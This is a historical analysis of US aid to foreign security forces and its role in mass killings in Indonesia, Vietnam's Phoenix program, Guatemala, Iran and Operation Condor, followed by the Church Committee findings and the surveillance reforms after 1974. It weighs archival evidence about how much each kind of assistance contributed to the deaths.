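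Robinson attributes the killing and its timing to the attitudes and strength of the army's regional commanders. In Aceh, where the commanders were united against the PKI and had many loyal troops, mass killing began at once. In North Sumatra it started only after a fiercely anti-communist general replaced a left-leaning one at the end of October. On Bali there was almost no killing for two months, until the governor and the local commander had lost their influence and paratroops arrived from Java. In West Java, General Ibrahim Adjie also strongly opposed the PKI, but he chose mass arrest, and relatively few people died there. *Mechanics of Mass Murder* (Melvin, 2017) adds Indonesian intelligence records from Aceh in which the military leadership describes the campaign as an "annihilation operation".

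The army and its helpers also made their own lists. An English engineer told British diplomats that the local commander at Pasuruan, in East Java, had sorted PKI members into five categories and had orders to kill everyone in the first three. Militiamen in Kediri received lists of detainees from the district military command and chose whom to execute. John Hughes, who won a Pulitzer Prize for his reporting from Indonesia, told Wines that the army had plenty of names and that everybody knew who the party's local cadres were.

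That argument is persuasive for a village, but less so for the party's middle ranks. In a 1997 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Kadane wrote that, according to former officials, the army's files covered the PKI's national leaders but missed thousands of people who ran it in the regions and towns or worked for it secretly. Green told her that keeping such files under Sukarno would have been dangerous because the party had sympathisers throughout the armed forces. His 1966 dispatch supports this, and he wrote it long before he had a reputation to defend. Masters, however, told Kadane that the Indonesian military were not "village idiots" and could find communist leaders unaided.

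The lists probably helped the army find some regional organisers and union officials sooner, or in greater numbers, than it would have alone, but they probably made little difference to the overall toll. Nobody has traced a particular death to one of Martens's names. The ticks on the embassy's copy cannot establish such a link, because the army may already have known about the same people.

Other American help may have mattered more. Kadane's letter describes powerful mobile radios that the US Air Force secretly flew in for Suharto's headquarters. Until then, troops on Java and the outer islands could not talk directly to Jakarta. The NSA listened in on the new network, and one former official told Kadane that it overheard Suharto's intelligence unit ordering the killing of particular people at particular places. Her account rests on officials she did not name, but Simpson's *Accomplices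 in atrocity* confirms from documents that the army asked for such equipment and that the embassy thought it "critical". American help also included small arms and a payment of 50 million rupiahs to a civilian action group. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Indonesia to the Department of State*, Ambassador Green backed the payment and described the group as "still carrying burden of current repressive efforts".

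The Indonesian army's purge did not depend on foreign aid. Howland, in the CIA's *Lessons of Sept 30*, stressed the "uniquely indigenous character" even of the events that led to the attack on the generals. Robinson holds the army chiefly responsible for the killings that followed, though he has no doubt that the United States and Britain helped make the violence possible. Suharto was taking a large risk in October 1965, and he could see from the money, radios and names the United States provided that a superpower approved.

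### The Phoenix Program in South Vietnam

William Colby ran the CIA's Far East division in 1965 and later became director of the agency. He told Kadane that identifying the PKI's structure was "exactly" what he later set up in Vietnam, but afterwards said she had misused the remark. He was referring to Phoenix, which American and South Vietnamese officials ran together from late 1967. It targeted the civilians who kept the communist insurgency going, such as tax collectors, supply officers and political organisers. The Americans called them the Viet Cong infrastructure, or VCI. To "neutralize" them meant to kill them, capture them or persuade them to change sides.

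Phoenix was the first large program of this kind to depend on a computer. Local offices pooled what the police, the army, the CIA and paid informers knew about a suspect, and clerks entered it in a national file. The surviving version covers 73,712 people, with up to 45 facts about each. These facts include the suspect's alleged role in the insurgency, whether the authorities had confirmed it, what had happened to the suspect and which force was responsible.

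According to Readex, a publisher of historical newspapers, the rules required three witnesses to justify a detention. But witnesses were often informers with debts or grudges, and officials could hold a suspect without a criminal trial for renewable terms of up to two years. Saigon also set monthly quotas, which in 1969 totaled 1,800 neutralizations a month nationwide. A district chief who was short of his quota had good reason to arrest someone on weak evidence, or to report a villager killed in a firefight as a tax collector.

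Colby told Congress in July 1971 that the program had neutralized 67,282 people since 1968. Of these, 31% were dead, 26% had changed sides, and the rest were captured or sentenced. By the end of 1972, the official total was 81,740, including 26,369 killed.

These figures look more exact than they are. *Vietnam's Kill-Capture Raids* (2011), a blog post with long extracts from a history of the program, describes how the allies counted captives as neutralized but soon released them, and some then rejoined the insurgency. In the same extracts, a US naval officer recalled that his side captured 1,000 to 1,200 VCI a month in the Mekong delta. The official total for all neutralizations across South Vietnam averages about 1,360 a month. Either the delta accounted for most of the program's neutralizations, or people were using the term VCI very loosely.

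Critics called Phoenix an assassination program. The CIA rejected this, and briefing notes it released decades later (CIA, 2017) were meant to help a witness explain how most of the dead members of the Viet Cong infrastructure (VCI) had died and why "killed" did not mean "executed". The defence has some merit. Thomas Thayer, who analysed the war's statistics for the Pentagon, found that most of the people the program counted as killed had died in ordinary military operations, and only a small minority in operations that targeted them by name.

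If soldiers usually killed first and officials decided afterwards that the dead had belonged to the Viet Cong infrastructure (VCI), the Phoenix program's figures are weak evidence of who the dead were. Kalyvas and Kocher, in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, use Phoenix as evidence that staying out of a rebellion often gave civilians no protection. Many of the victims had never been confirmed as VCI members, while known organisers were harder to catch because they had networks to warn and hide them. William Colby, who had overseen the program, could not assure Congress in 1971 that it could tell a VCI member from a loyal citizen.

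The computer could have exposed the problem, because it recorded whether a suspect was confirmed, but it was mostly used to produce totals for Saigon and Washington. The file is also limited as evidence today, because every entry began with an official who had a quota to meet.

### Police aid and disappearances in Guatemala

Guatemala's political registers began after a force organised by the CIA overthrew President Jacobo Árbenz in June 1954. By the end of the year, the new government's anti-communist committee, which the CIA helped establish, had registered some 70,000 people. American police advisers arrived soon afterwards and stayed until 1974. They found the National Police's records in disorder and pressed for central files with fingerprints and indexes, like those of an American police department. Any police force needs such files to investigate ordinary crime, but in Guatemala the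 clerks who kept them also filed reports on students and trade unionists.

The clearest link between American advice and identifiable victims comes from Guatemala in March 1966. John Longan, an American police adviser stationed in Venezuela, went to Guatemala City in late 1965, when guerrillas were kidnapping wealthy people for ransom. He recommended coordinated raids and helped set up a secret operations room in the presidential compound, where police and army officers could combine their information. In early March, the security forces seized about thirty people on the left, including Víctor Manuel Gutiérrez, a former congressman and union leader, then tortured and killed them. The government denied holding them. The CIA reported the secret executions to Washington within weeks.

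American aid also paid for a regional telecommunications centre in the same compound. It connected the police with the army and with security services in neighbouring countries, and its staff kept files on suspects. The centre grew into a presidential intelligence unit under later names, and Guatemala's truth commission held that unit responsible for disappearances and murders. The commission estimated in 1999 that more than 200,000 people had died or disappeared in the civil war of 1960 to 1996. It attributed 93% of the violations it documented to the state and its paramilitary allies.

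For years the police denied having any records of the disappeared. In July 2005, officials from the human rights ombudsman's office were inspecting a police compound in the capital for explosives when they found the National Police's archive mouldering in rooms there. It held about 80 million pages, going back to the nineteenth century.

The archive has helped convict people. Edgar Fernando García, a student and union activist, disappeared in Guatemala City in February 1984. Archivists found the plans for the police operation in the area where he was taken and a recommendation of medals for the officers who carried it out. In 2010 a court sentenced two of these officers to 40 years in prison, and in 2013 another court gave the same sentence to Héctor Bol de la Cruz, the former police director. Statisticians who sampled the collection also testified about how orders and reports moved through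 the hierarchy, which made it hard for a commander to claim he had not known.

The archive proves less about the American contribution. García disappeared ten years after the police aid ended. The archive shows that the police watched people for their politics and kept orderly records of it. American advisers had certainly taught them to keep better records, but the archive does not show that the police needed those better records to find García. Army intelligence also took many of the disappeared, and its files are not in the collection. The link to American aid is far closer for the 1966 raids, which came within months of Longan's visit and used methods he had recommended.

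### SAVAK

The evidence that the United States trained Iran's security service, SAVAK, in torture is thin, although SAVAK is the usual example of such training. The CIA helped the Shah create the service in 1957 and trained its first officers. Israeli instructors largely took over in the early 1960s. By the mid-1970s, Amnesty International and others had documented widespread torture of political prisoners. Jesse Leaf, a former CIA analyst, told the *New York Times* in 1979 that a senior agency officer had instructed SAVAK in torture techniques, but he was repeating what colleagues had told him. Training can change how a whole service works without leaving evidence in any one prisoner's case. It is fair to hold the CIA partly responsible for SAVAK's existence and competence, but this evidence does not show which of SAVAK's methods came from the agency.

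### Knowledge, contribution and ignored objections

In most of these cases, American officials knew about the killings while their government was still providing help. The embassy in Jakarta was counting the dead while Martens's lists were still going out. In Guatemala, the CIA reported the secret executions of 1966, and the police aid continued for eight more years. Phoenix was different. The Americans helped run the program and received its figures every month, but they did not know how many of the people counted were what their files said they were.

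The most direct help was not necessarily the most harmful. The Indonesian army could use Martens's list only against the people on it, in a purge that had already begun, while the Guatemalan police could keep adding names to their files long after the advisers left. But it is much harder to show what a course in record-keeping did than to show that Martens supplied names.

Simpson found that no American official spoke out against the Indonesian massacres during the killing. Howard Federspiel, then the State Department's intelligence specialist on Indonesia, told Kadane that nobody cared about the butchery "as long as they were Communists". Senator Robert Kennedy publicly condemned the slaughter in January 1966, but this had no effect on policy. In Vietnam, a 1970 directive barred American advisers from taking part in assassinations and let anyone who found the work repugnant transfer out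 without harm to his career. The program continued with replacements for those who left.

The best-argued objections concerned Guatemala. In October 1967 the State Department's own intelligence bureau warned that the counter-insurgency was running out of control. In March 1968 Viron Vaky, recently the second-ranking diplomat at the embassy there, wrote a memorandum accusing his government of condoning the terror and perhaps encouraging it. He argued that this was morally wrong and bad policy, because it drove moderates away and made American talk of democracy look false. His superiors filed the memorandum and changed nothing. In 1971 a Senate staff member reported that after 14 years of American instruction the Guatemalan police had not learned the restraint they were taught, and that Guatemalans now associated the United States with police terror. Congress ended the police aid program in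 1974.

In this period, restraint most clearly saved lives in West Java, where General Adjie decided to imprison communists rather than kill them. Adjie was on the receiving side of the aid, and no supplier had made this restraint a condition.

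## Operation Condor and the governments that knew of it, 1975 to 1980

Operation Condor was a partnership between neighbouring governments, unlike the cases of Indonesia and Guatemala, where a superpower helped a local army or police force. From late 1975 the military governments of southern South America exchanged information on one another's exiled opponents, and within a year they were planning to kill some of them together. American officials learned of this early. They alerted European governments to the murders planned on their soil, but a warning meant for the South American governments never reached them.

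### From shared files to joint killing

On 25 November 1975, secret police chiefs from Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay and Uruguay met in Santiago as guests of DINA, the secret police of Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet. According to the agenda, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), they meant to set up "something similar to INTERPOL" but "dedicated to Subversion". By the end of the third day they had agreed on a system of collaboration, and a Uruguayan delegate had proposed naming it Condor, after Chile's national bird. Brazil joined in 1976, and Peru and Ecuador in 1978.

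At first Operation Condor resembled ordinary intelligence liaison. Its member governments had a common enemy in the Revolutionary Coordinating Junta, an alliance of guerrilla groups from Argentina, Chile, Uruguay, Bolivia and Paraguay. Raymond Warren, head of the CIA's Latin America division, noted in his memorandum *Potential Political and Security Ramifications of "Operation Condor"* (1976) that the Junta had Cuban support and millions of dollars from the ransoms of American executives. The Junta was also suspected of murdering a Uruguayan military attaché and a Bolivian ambassador in Paris.

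The plans changed at a second meeting in Santiago, from 31 May to 2 June 1976. The members decided to build "a basic computerized data bank" that would centralise their records on left-wing opponents, and Chile agreed to join Argentina and Uruguay in covert operations against the Junta. By late July the CIA (1976) had an outline of the whole organisation from a source with access to its plans:

- A central archive in Santiago would hold the files.
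- CONDORTEL would handle communications. Brazil was expected to supply equipment for it.
- CONDOREJE would run operations. Each of the six members was to send two officers to a command office in Buenos Aires.

Condor representatives in Paris would find out where the targets lived and report to Buenos Aires, which would then send its own officers. A week later, according to the CIA's *Further Developments in the Plans and Intentions of ‘Condor’* (1976), the members intended to work from a single target list instead of separate national ones.

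The unit that was to do the killing had the code name Teseo, after the Greek hero Theseus. Its founders wrote rules requiring each member to contribute $10,000 for operations and pay dues of $200 a month for the office. They estimated the cost of an agent abroad at $3,500 for ten days, plus $1,000 for clothes on a first mission. Kornbluh (2025), in *Operation Condor*, quotes the procedure for choosing victims, which let each representative propose a target and a simple majority decide. A government could therefore help kill someone it had no quarrel with.

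Paraguay's president, Alfredo Stroessner, stayed out of Teseo on the advice of his security officers, because he wanted nothing to do with a unit that used "underworld tactics" and operated across borders. Argentina kept pressing him, and offered to train his men and pay his share. The CIA's *Continued Argentine Pressure to Persuade Paraguay to Change Its Decision* (1977) records that he still refused, but wanted Paraguay to keep giving the other services information on subversive groups. Brazil took a similar position. Both governments kept their own officers off the murder teams but helped partners who had not ruled out taking part, and neither seems to have asked those partners to restrict how they used what it supplied.

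### Who counted as subversive

On 3 August 1976 Harry Shlaudeman, the State Department's senior official for Latin America, sent Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a long briefing on the region's military governments, titled *The “Third World War” and South America*. He reported that the governments were joining forces against "subversion", which increasingly meant "non-violent dissent from the left and center left". He quoted an unnamed reporter who said the word had "grown to include nearly anyone who opposes government policy".

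Shlaudeman saw a serious guerrilla threat in Argentina, and he believed that Uruguay's foreign minister was probably right to think himself a target. But the armed forces of Chile and Uruguay had nearly destroyed the Marxist left, and he wrote that the torturers had "difficulty finding logical victims". He thought the armed forces were still fighting partly out of self-interest, since the officers' pride, salaries and equipment budgets depended on there being a war.

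The target lists widened in the same way. The Uruguayans definitely meant to include Hugo Cores, a leader of an armed group, but they were also considering Wilson Ferreira Aldunate, an opposition politician whom the CIA's source did not regard as a terrorist. The source added that some leaders of Amnesty International might be chosen. In a May 1977 report published by the National Security Archive (2016), the CIA repeated that non-terrorists were candidates for assassination. These were names under discussion, and the reports do not show that Condor killed anyone from Amnesty.

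Sharing files across borders made a loose definition more dangerous. Shlaudeman worried about people facing "persecution by foreign police acting on indirect, unknown information". An Argentine officer who received a Uruguayan file could do little to check it, and the person it described could not answer it. Some of the information came from people trying to help the refugees. In mid-1976 the CIA reported that Chilean and Uruguayan officers had raided a human rights office in Buenos Aires and stolen its refugee records.

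### Dinges's count of the victims

In *Condor’s Legacy, “Teseo,” and Assassination in Washington DC*, the journalist John Dinges counts 654 victims, all of whom he has identified by name. Of these, 384 died and 270 survived. Thirty-eight of the victims were children, and almost half were Uruguayan. Security forces captured 469 of them in Argentina, where thousands of exiles had gone after the coups in Uruguay and Chile. Their captors secretly moved about one in four to another country.

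Kornbluh and the National Security Archive place all these victims between 1976 and 1980, but the count runs from the Chilean coup of September 1973 to 1981. Dinges, in *Transnational Repression*, describes it as covering both Condor and "Pre-Condor". Chile detained 831 foreigners in the weeks and months after the coup, often with interrogators from their home countries present, but Dinges includes only the 49 whom the regime executed. A second database, covering 1969 to 1981, lists at least 763 victims of cross-border operations, according to ALAI's *The CIA’s secret global war against the Left*.

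Either figure is small compared with the number of their own citizens these governments killed or disappeared. In a 1978 cable published by the National Security Archive, a DINA agent in Buenos Aires reported that Argentine military intelligence had counted 22,000 dead and disappeared in Argentina since 1975. The generals could do this without Condor, but they needed it to reach people who had already escaped abroad. The Argentine police had little reason to look for a Uruguayan trade unionist unless someone in Montevideo gave them the name, so the exchange of information probably made a large difference to the exiles.

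### The encryption machines

Condor's members encrypted their messages on machines made by Crypto AG, a Swiss company secretly owned by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Kornbluh (2020), in *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years*, traces the arrangement to the early 1950s, when the firm's founder, Boris Hagelin, let the NSA decide which countries received machines it could break. The CIA and the BND bought the company in 1970 for $5.75 million. Condor's communications network, CONDORTEL, first used a mechanical model, the CX-52, and Argentina provided newer electronic models in 1977. Miller and Mueller (2020), in *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage*, concluded that the CIA was in effect supplying rigged equipment to some of the most brutal governments in South America and was uniquely placed to know what they did.

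The NSA and the CIA have still not released the intercepts, so outsiders cannot tell which Condor messages they decoded or how quickly. The released reports from 1976 rely largely on informants inside Condor. Ownership of Crypto AG therefore does not prove that anyone in Washington read about a particular murder in advance.

The machines probably added little to the harm. Condor's members could have bought encryption elsewhere, and the equipment they chose made them easier to watch. The more serious complaint is about what the owners did with their knowledge. Miller and Mueller found no sign in the documents that the spy agencies, or senior officials who saw the intelligence, made any substantial effort to expose or stop the abuses.

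People disagree about whether the governments that knew of Condor had a duty to act. John Sifton of Human Rights Watch told reporters that knowledge of atrocities always creates a moral obligation and, in extreme cases, a legal one. A former senior CIA official called such standards unrealistic. He recalled that in the Second World War the Allies sometimes let a German attack go ahead, even if it meant losing a ship, because reacting would have revealed that they were reading the enemy's messages. In his view, an intelligence service collects information and policymakers decide what to do about it. Neither man cited a specific rule that would have required the CIA to act in the 1970s.

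The wartime comparison is partly right, because a service that exposes its source also loses every later warning from it, but it justifies silence only when there is no safe way to act. In 1976 the CIA did alert European governments, and the American ambassador in Chile suggested presenting the intelligence as a rumour. The NSA not only hid its source from Condor but also resisted requests for help from the FBI and the Justice Department as they investigated a Condor-assisted murder in Washington.

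### The warning to France

In late July 1976 Warren told his superiors that Chile, Argentina and Uruguay were organising teams to "liquidate" people abroad. He asked what the CIA could do to prevent this, and insisted that nobody must be able to accuse the agency of taking part. A Senate committee had recently exposed the CIA's own assassination plots. On 17 August he reported that the agency had acted as soon as it learned of the plans. Censors have blacked out the rest of the passage, but Michael Glennon, a Senate staff member with access to the CIA's reports, wrote in a 1979 study that the CIA had warned France and Portugal, whose governments had warned the possible targets.

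The threat in Europe was real. An FBI (1976) cable named the same two countries as possible sites for attacks. The State Department's intelligence bureau later concluded, in a report released through the National Security Archive (2017), that Argentina, Uruguay and Chile had "followed through on plans for West European operations". Dinges has documented 21 operations outside the member countries, 15 of them in Europe. In the only one of the 15 that ended in a death, Condor agents seized Noemí Gianotti de Molfino in Peru and killed her in a Madrid hotel. Another, which Chile launched alone in 1975, badly wounded the Chilean politician Bernardo Leighton and his wife in Rome. The other 13 failed, mostly because the teams gave up, sometimes after arriving.

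Dinges thinks European services detected and stopped most of these operations after the CIA alerted them, though he concedes that the details are sketchy. The teams also had no friendly police to help them, and summaries in the State Department's *Chile* show that in August 1976 the three governments suspended their European plan until Brazil decided whether to take part. Still, the warning very probably saved lives, because it went to governments that wanted to prevent the murders and had the police to do it, and it did not depend on the goodwill of anyone in Santiago.

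Its scope was narrow. Warren was worried about the CIA's relations with European services, and he wanted the regimes told that the United States took "no issue" with their plans to collect and coordinate information on terrorism within the region. Ernest Siracusa, the ambassador to Uruguay, had argued in July that Washington could hardly object to cooperation it had "long urged". Kornbluh rejects the common accusation that the United States fostered Condor, and the documents support him. But they also show American officials approving the exchange of information while objecting to assassination, even though the first led to the second for exiles in Buenos Aires, where most of the victims were taken.

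The CIA was also slower to warn an American, Congressman Edward Koch, who had sponsored a ban on military aid to Uruguay. In late July two Uruguayan officers threatened to kill him. The National Security Archive's *Lifting of Pinochet's Immunity Renews Focus on Operation Condor* (2004) explains that the agency took no action because the men had been drinking and because it did not believe these governments could carry out an assassination in the United States. It told Koch about the threat two months later, after they had carried one out there.

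### The warning that nobody delivered

On 23 August 1976, with Kissinger's approval, the State Department instructed its ambassadors in Chile, Argentina and Uruguay to see the head of state or the highest suitable official. They were to express "deep concern" about rumours of plans to assassinate politicians and others, both inside the region and abroad, and to say that such killings would create "a most serious moral and political problem".

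David Popper, the ambassador in Santiago, objected the next day in *Telegram 8210 From the Embassy in Chile to the Department of State*, writing that Pinochet "might well take as an insult" any suggestion that he was involved. Popper thought Pinochet probably knew nothing about Condor, although a CIA source had said earlier that month that Manuel Contreras, the head of DINA, would coordinate target lists with Pinochet. Popper proposed that someone speak to Contreras instead. He also asked whether any killing was imminent and ended with "Please advise", but he got no answer for six weeks.

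In Montevideo, Siracusa feared that raising the matter with the Uruguayan generals would put his life in danger. He asked for new instructions and said there seemed to be time, because recent reports suggested that Condor's operations were on hold. On 30 August, Shlaudeman urged Kissinger to go ahead in Uruguay by a different route, explaining that the aim was to prevent "a series of international murders".

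Kissinger replied from Lusaka on 16 September. He declined to approve the message to Montevideo and "instructed that no further action be taken on this matter", according to the cable published in *Kissinger Blocked Demarche on International Assassinations to Condor States* (Kornbluh, 2010). On 20 September Shlaudeman told his deputy, William Luers, to pass the instruction on to the ambassadors, adding that for some weeks there had been no reports of an intention to activate the scheme.

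The next morning a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister and Pinochet's leading critic in exile, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt. That same day the ambassador in Buenos Aires met Argentina's president, and his reports of the conversation contain nothing about Condor.

Kissinger later disputed this account. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger cable heightens suspicions about 1976 Operation Condor killings*, he maintained that he had meant to hold back only the approach to Uruguay and that the instructions to the other ambassadors "were never rescinded". The memorandum he was answering did concern Uruguay. But Shlaudeman, who no longer remembered the exchange, told the newspaper that he must have been carrying out Kissinger's orders when he called off all three approaches. By the time Kissinger's cable ended the effort, it had already stalled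 in Chile, where it mattered most, because Popper had not acted and nobody in Washington had answered him.

A CIA officer finally raised the subject with Contreras on 3 October. Contreras denied that Condor did anything but exchange intelligence, and said he already knew of the American concern. In the memorandum *Operation Condor*, Shlaudeman told Kissinger that this was "sufficient action for the time being". Nothing in the memorandum suggests that the officer asked Contreras about the bomb.

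### Whether a warning would have saved Letelier

No senior American official warned Chile before the bombing. There is no evidence that Kissinger knew of the plot against Letelier, but his government had a lead. In July, Contreras had used the Condor network to ask Paraguay for help, and the Paraguayans gave two Chilean agents false passports for a trip to the United States. The American ambassador in Paraguay found out and reported the mission to the CIA without knowing its purpose. The CIA later concluded that Pinochet had personally ordered the murder.

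We can only guess what a warning would have achieved, and the people closest to the events differed in how sure they were. Luers wrote in his memoirs that "an immediate and forceful presentation to Pinochet" could have headed off the attack. Dinges finds it hard to believe that Pinochet would have gone ahead after hearing directly from Kissinger, his most important ally. Thomas Boyatt, the second-ranking diplomat in Santiago, believed that even a talk with Contreras would have made a difference, then added, "Or at least it might have." Hewson Ryan, another of Shlaudeman's deputies, said he did not know. The political scientist J. Patrice McSherry thought a warning might well have been a major deterrent, but that no one could be certain.

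When the CIA learned that Condor planned to open a station in Miami, it raised objections with its contacts in the members' intelligence services, and the station never opened. This supports the optimists because it suggests that Condor's members took American objections seriously when American territory was involved. However, the account comes from CIA briefers, who had reason to describe their own intervention as a success. It is also easier to abandon a planned office than to call off a murder after the agents have their orders.

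There are also reasons to doubt that a warning would have stopped the attack. Chile had gone ahead while Brazil was objecting to killings in Europe. Pinochet and Contreras had kept the Letelier operation outside Teseo, so they could have told themselves that a message about Condor did not apply to it. The version Popper preferred would have reached only Contreras, framed as a rumour too shocking to believe. A blunt message to Pinochet in late August would still have had a good chance of stopping the attack, because it would have shown him that Chile would be the first suspect. The softer version would have had a smaller chance. Following up the passports might have been more useful than either message, since it did not depend on changing Pinochet's mind.

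### The trials and the surviving records

The FBI investigated the murders in Washington, as it had not done for the hundreds of earlier victims in South America. Robert Scherrer, the FBI's representative in Buenos Aires, described Condor in a cable a week after the bombing. He made its existence public in 1979, when he testified at the trial of several Cuban exiles who had helped the Chileans. Chile refused to extradite Contreras, but in November 1993, after Pinochet had left power, a Chilean court convicted Contreras of the murders and sentenced him to seven years in prison. British police later arrested Pinochet in London on a Spanish warrant, and in May 2004 a Chilean court removed his immunity from prosecution for Condor's crimes.

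Documents were important in these cases because so many witnesses had disappeared. When a court in Buenos Aires tried 25 former senior officers, Carlos Osorio of the National Security Archive testified for ten hours and put 100 documents into evidence, according to History News Network's *Revealed*. Francesca Lessa, who has studied the prosecutions, counts 50 proceedings that sent more than 100 former officials to prison. Condor's members had written down minutes, dues and voting rules, which helped them work together and later provided evidence of a joint plan.

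The files also changed what people knew about when Washington learned of Condor. For years Scherrer's cable was almost the only document available, and it suggested that Washington found out after Letelier's death. The Nation's *Pulling Back the Veil on Condor* counts six documents in which CIA and State Department officials had discussed Condor's assassination plans before he died. An American official also heard about a later operation while it was under way. In June 1980 Argentine agents and the Peruvian military kidnapped four Argentine exiles in Lima. An Argentine intelligence source told James Blystone, a security officer at the American embassy in Buenos Aires, that the prisoners would be sent home through Bolivia, interrogated and "permanently disappeared".

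Most of these records came out between 1998 and 2019, decades after the crimes, and many still have large gaps. Kornbluh has asked the CIA and the NSA to release the Crypto AG intercepts too, and to give priority to human rights cases, because the intercepts may show what happened to people whose families are still looking for them.

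## The reforms after 1974 and whom they protected

While Condor was taking shape in South America, Congress was investigating the American intelligence agencies and writing new rules for them. The rules on surveillance mainly protected Americans and changed much of what the agencies did. The rules on aid to foreign police and armies were meant to protect people abroad, but successive administrations interpreted most of them narrowly, and there was one they never complied with.

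Much of the evidence came from the Senate committee that had exposed the CIA's assassination plots. Frank Church of Idaho chaired it in 1975 and 1976, and a large part of its work concerned domestic surveillance.

### What the Church Committee found

COINTELPRO, short for counterintelligence program, was the FBI's effort from 1956 to 1971 to "disrupt" and "neutralize" political groups in the United States. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), which draws on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents, counts 2,370 actions the Bureau approved. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and spread false claims that members of violent groups were police informers. They reported at least four assaults among the results. When investigators asked a section chief whether luck or planning explained why nobody had been killed because of the informer claims,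 he said "it just happened that way."

The FBI applied its categories as loosely as South American governments applied "subversion". It listed Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a "hate group", and nobody at the Bureau could define the New Left except as "more or less an attitude". One former Attorney General testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing. Another said that stopping it would have been politically impossible for him.

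The agencies had also built registers of names. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), FBI headquarters had opened more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters and compiled a computerised index of almost 1.5 million names from them. At one point the FBI had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. This list resembled the target lists in the foreign cases, but nobody ever ordered the arrests.

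The NSA kept a watch list of names to look for in the international messages it intercepted. In October 1967 the army asked the agency for anything it could find on foreign influence over the peace and "Black Power" movements. Over the next six years other agencies, above all the FBI, put about 1,200 American names on the list. From 1969 the NSA ran the part concerning protest under the code name MINARET. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* dates the list's peak to early 1973, when it held 600 American names and 6,000 foreign ones. The NSA produced about 2,000 reports from the American names between 1969 and 1973, and it had destroyed the earlier reports. The committee found no significant foreign support for, or control of, the protesters.

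Most of the messages were personal and harmless. The NSA kept its own name off the reports because they concerned Americans. The Justice Department learned of the list in 1973 only because an official was checking for wiretaps in a criminal case. The Attorney General called the list legally questionable. The NSA then stopped using Americans' names, but nobody raised the same legal question about the 6,000 foreigners.

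### What the telegraph companies asked for

From August 1945 to May 1975, three telegraph companies gave copies of international telegrams to the army, and later the NSA, under a program called SHAMROCK. RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over almost everything they carried, while Western Union International supplied only some foreign traffic. In the program's last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

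Wartime censorship had given the army access to these messages, and the army wanted to keep it in peacetime. Two army representatives went to New York in August 1945. An ITT official "very definitely and finally refused", so they persuaded Western Union to cooperate, then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that refused. ITT then agreed. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives were willing to ignore this advice if the Attorney General would protect the companies from the consequences, but the surviving documents do not show that he promised this before the program began.

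In 1947 the companies asked for further assurances from the President, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Defense that the program was essential and that nobody would prosecute them. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave these assurances in December, saying that he spoke for President Truman, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his office tried to get Congress to relax the law forbidding carriers to disclose messages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the change in a closed session, but Forrestal's representative did not want an open debate and the bill went no further. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurances in 1949. There is no evidence that the companies ever asked again, though the program ran for another 26 years.

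Both sides denied that the companies received money or favours, so they got only two promises in return, from men who soon left office. The companies asked for nothing for their customers. They understood from the start that the government wanted only the traffic of foreign intelligence targets, as the Church Committee (1975) reported at a public hearing, but they never asked what the NSA was actually reading.

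While the telegrams arrived on paper tape and microfilm, there were too many for staff to select by content. Nobody revisited the 1945 arrangement when RCA Global and ITT switched to magnetic tape in the 1960s, though the change let the NSA search the traffic by computer for names, including those of Americans on its watch list.

Louis Tordella, the NSA deputy director in charge of SHAMROCK, insisted that the companies bore no blame because they had trusted the government and acted out of patriotism. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider, who led the committee's inquiry into the program, recalls replying that by handing over the tapes, the companies had let the government use them however it wanted. Snider had the better argument, because the companies had worried about legality from the first week and should have asked questions.

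According to Western Union International, one of its executives found the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room in 1965 and demanded a written request, but the NSA removed the machine instead. The NSA's records date the discovery to 1968 and do not show that the machine was removed. Some copying continued until 1972, when company officials discovered it and stopped it.

### How the surveillance rules work

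In February 1976, before Congress could act, President Gerald Ford issued Executive Order 11905, which set limits on each agency and banned political assassination. *CI in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s* describes the order as an attempt to sidestep legislation. Ford's Attorney General, Edward Levi, then issued guidelines that tied the FBI's domestic security investigations to signs of violence and crime. The Bureau had more than 21,000 such investigations open in mid-1973 and 626 in September 1976. Part of that drop came before the guidelines, while Congress was still investigating, but the drop is one of the clearest changes in conduct from the period. Later attorneys general were able to loosen the guidelines because Congress never turned them into law.

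The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The committees authorise the agencies' budgets, hear classified evidence and receive notice of covert operations. Since 1980 the law has required the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". They cannot veto an operation, but they can press for changes and cut off funding. This was a large step, because when Snider began his work, the two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had just one staff member cleared to know about it. The new committees still depend on what the agencies tell them.

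The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires intelligence agencies to get a court order before eavesdropping on someone inside the United States. With the Attorney General's approval, the agency applies to a special court of federal judges. It must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and follow rules that limit what it keeps and shares about other people. The order compels the telephone company to help and protects it from lawsuits, which is roughly what the telegraph companies had wanted in 1945. The court sits in secret and usually hears only from the government.

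FISA gives the most protection to "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, and American companies or associations. The court may not treat a US person as a foreign agent solely because of speech or protest that the Constitution protects, a rule that would have excluded much of the MINARET list.

Executive Order 12333, signed by President Ronald Reagan in 1981, governs most of what FISA leaves out, especially collection abroad. Agencies may collect, keep and share information about US persons only under procedures the Attorney General has approved, and they must use the least intrusive method feasible. The order also renews the ban on assassination and forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what it prohibits. It did not require an agency to stop a murder that a partner was planning on its own. A president can rewrite the order without the approval of Congress.

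| Whom an agency targets | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Anyone inside the United States | An individual order from the FISA court, on stricter grounds for a US person |
| A US person abroad | The Attorney General's approval, and since 2008 a court order as well |
| A foreigner abroad, through an American company | Yearly court approval of the program as a whole (Section 702 of FISA) |
| A foreigner abroad, by other means outside the country | No court approval, only internal rules under Executive Order 12333 |

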